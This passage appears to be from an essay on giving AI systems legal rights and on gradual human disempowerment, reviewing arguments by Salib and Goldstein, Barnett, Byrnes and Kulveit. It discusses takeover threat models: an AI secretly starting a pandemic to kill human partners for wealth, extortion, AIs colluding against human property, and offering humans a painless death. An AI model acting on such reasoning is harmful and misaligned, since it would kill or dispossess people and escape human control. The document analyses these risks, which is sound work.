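Salib and Goldstein propose giving AI systems the right to make contracts, own property and sue for damage. Courts could then enforce small deals, such as trading computing time for a cancer drug, but not a treaty against destroying the other side, because the victim would no longer exist to sue. In their model, each side gets a payoff of 3 from every deal, so after 1,667 deals it has more than the 5,000 it could get from a successful attack.

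This calculation leaves out impatience. Salib and Goldstein say that including it would generally just increase the number of deals needed, but that is true only if the parties are very patient. An endless series of deals is worth 3/(1 − δ), which is more than 5,000 only when δ is above 0.9994. If δ is 0.99, the whole series is worth 300, so no number of deals would be enough. With one deal a day, a δ of 0.9994 means valuing earnings three years away at about half of today's. An AI that expected to run for centuries might easily be that patient, but one that expected its owners to retrain it next month would not be. The payoffs are only illustrative, but any version of the argument requires the parties to give enough weight to future earnings.

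Even if both sides are patient, mutual attack remains an equilibrium. Suppose trade is worth 6,000 to each side, and a side that tries to trade with an attacker gets nothing. Trading is then better than attacking only if the other side is less than 50% likely to attack. Salib and Goldstein think legal rights would help here too, by showing AI systems that humans intend to trade.

Some evidence from human conflicts suggests that trade can promote peace. Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims have long traded with each other have had less religious violence. In an experiment, Israelis who had the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian shares became more likely to vote for peace. But the people in these cases had similar abilities and needs, and neither group could cheaply replace the other with machines.

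Salib and Goldstein would not let AI systems copy themselves freely, improve themselves or keep all their affairs private, because any of these might upset the balance of power. They take no firm position on votes for AI. They note that foreign companies and non-citizens own property securely in the United States, though many cannot vote. Successful trade between humans and AI systems would not amount to cooperative control. If AI systems came to run the government, people could likewise have enforceable contracts and a good income but no part in making the law.

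Barnett also favours legal rights for AI. He gives the example of an AI of about human ability that wants only paperclips. If it stole them, people might catch it and switch it off, whereas with property rights it could earn money and buy them. Steven Byrnes, who expects superintelligence to be ruthless by default, objects that an AI with property rights could get still more paperclips by also committing crimes in secret. He imagines an AI whose human business partners are managing their side of a contract badly. The AI, which can't get sick, could double its wealth by starting a pandemic that killed them. If it had a 40% chance of being caught and losing everything, it would still end up with 1.2 times its original wealth on average. If it values every unit of wealth equally, only a better than even chance of being caught would deter it, though an AI with diminishing returns to wealth would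 be more cautious.

According to Fearon's theory of war, both sides should prefer a bargain to a fight. Byrnes replies that the bargain here would be extortion, with people paying the AI not to release the disease. The AI could demand more the next day, and an AI that planned to attack secretly would not announce the threat. If AI systems became strong enough as a group, he says, they might offer people a painless death in return for not resisting. Even that offer fits the theory, because a bargain has to give each side only what it could have got by fighting, and people with no chance of winning could get nothing.

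Barnett thinks Byrnes underestimates social rules. In his view, people respect property largely because societies learned to discourage cheating, and AI systems that dealt with each other would have reason to learn to do the same. AI systems would also vary widely in ability, so a system that helped to rob the weakest might later be the weakest itself. This gives AI systems a good reason to protect one another's property but a weaker reason to protect ours. They could easily distinguish humans from AI systems, and an AI that will never have a human body has little to fear from a rule that strips only humans of their property.

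### Losing influence without a takeover

People could also lose their share of control without any AI wanting to take it. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Kulveit and colleagues, argues that ordinary, step-by-step progress in AI could be enough. Economies, cultures and governments have served people partly because they could not run without human work and thought. As AI systems take over that work, people lose some of their formal means of control, as well as the influence they had by taking part.

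Suppose Ana lets an AI system plan her routes, then buys vans that drive themselves, and then lets her system take orders directly from the shops' systems. Each change saves money. But she no longer has drivers who could stop a dangerous practice by refusing to work. The town now gets most of its taxes from firms run by AI, so the council has less need to please the residents. Ana still owns the business, but she no longer understands most of its decisions. If she insisted on approving each one, she would lose customers to Ben, whose system acts without waiting for his approval.

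This would remove the protection that people still have in Thompson's bleakest case, which is that they can withhold their future output. Withholding it protects them only while somebody needs that output.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises such scenarios for assuming that AI progress continues uninterrupted while people lose influence. Chip factories and power grids depend on working institutions, so if those institutions decayed, AI progress might slow too, which could give people more time. But institutions can fail most people and still serve an important industry well, as in some oil-rich states, and AI systems might take over maintaining whatever they depend on.

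A gradual loss leaves more opportunities to change course than a sudden takeover would. Kulveit and colleagues call for regulation, international coordination and new ways to strengthen human influence. But waiting would make such measures more expensive. A country that got a tenth of its income from AI systems could switch them off and be a tenth poorer. If it got 95% from them, its citizens might still have the legal right to switch them off but could hardly afford to.
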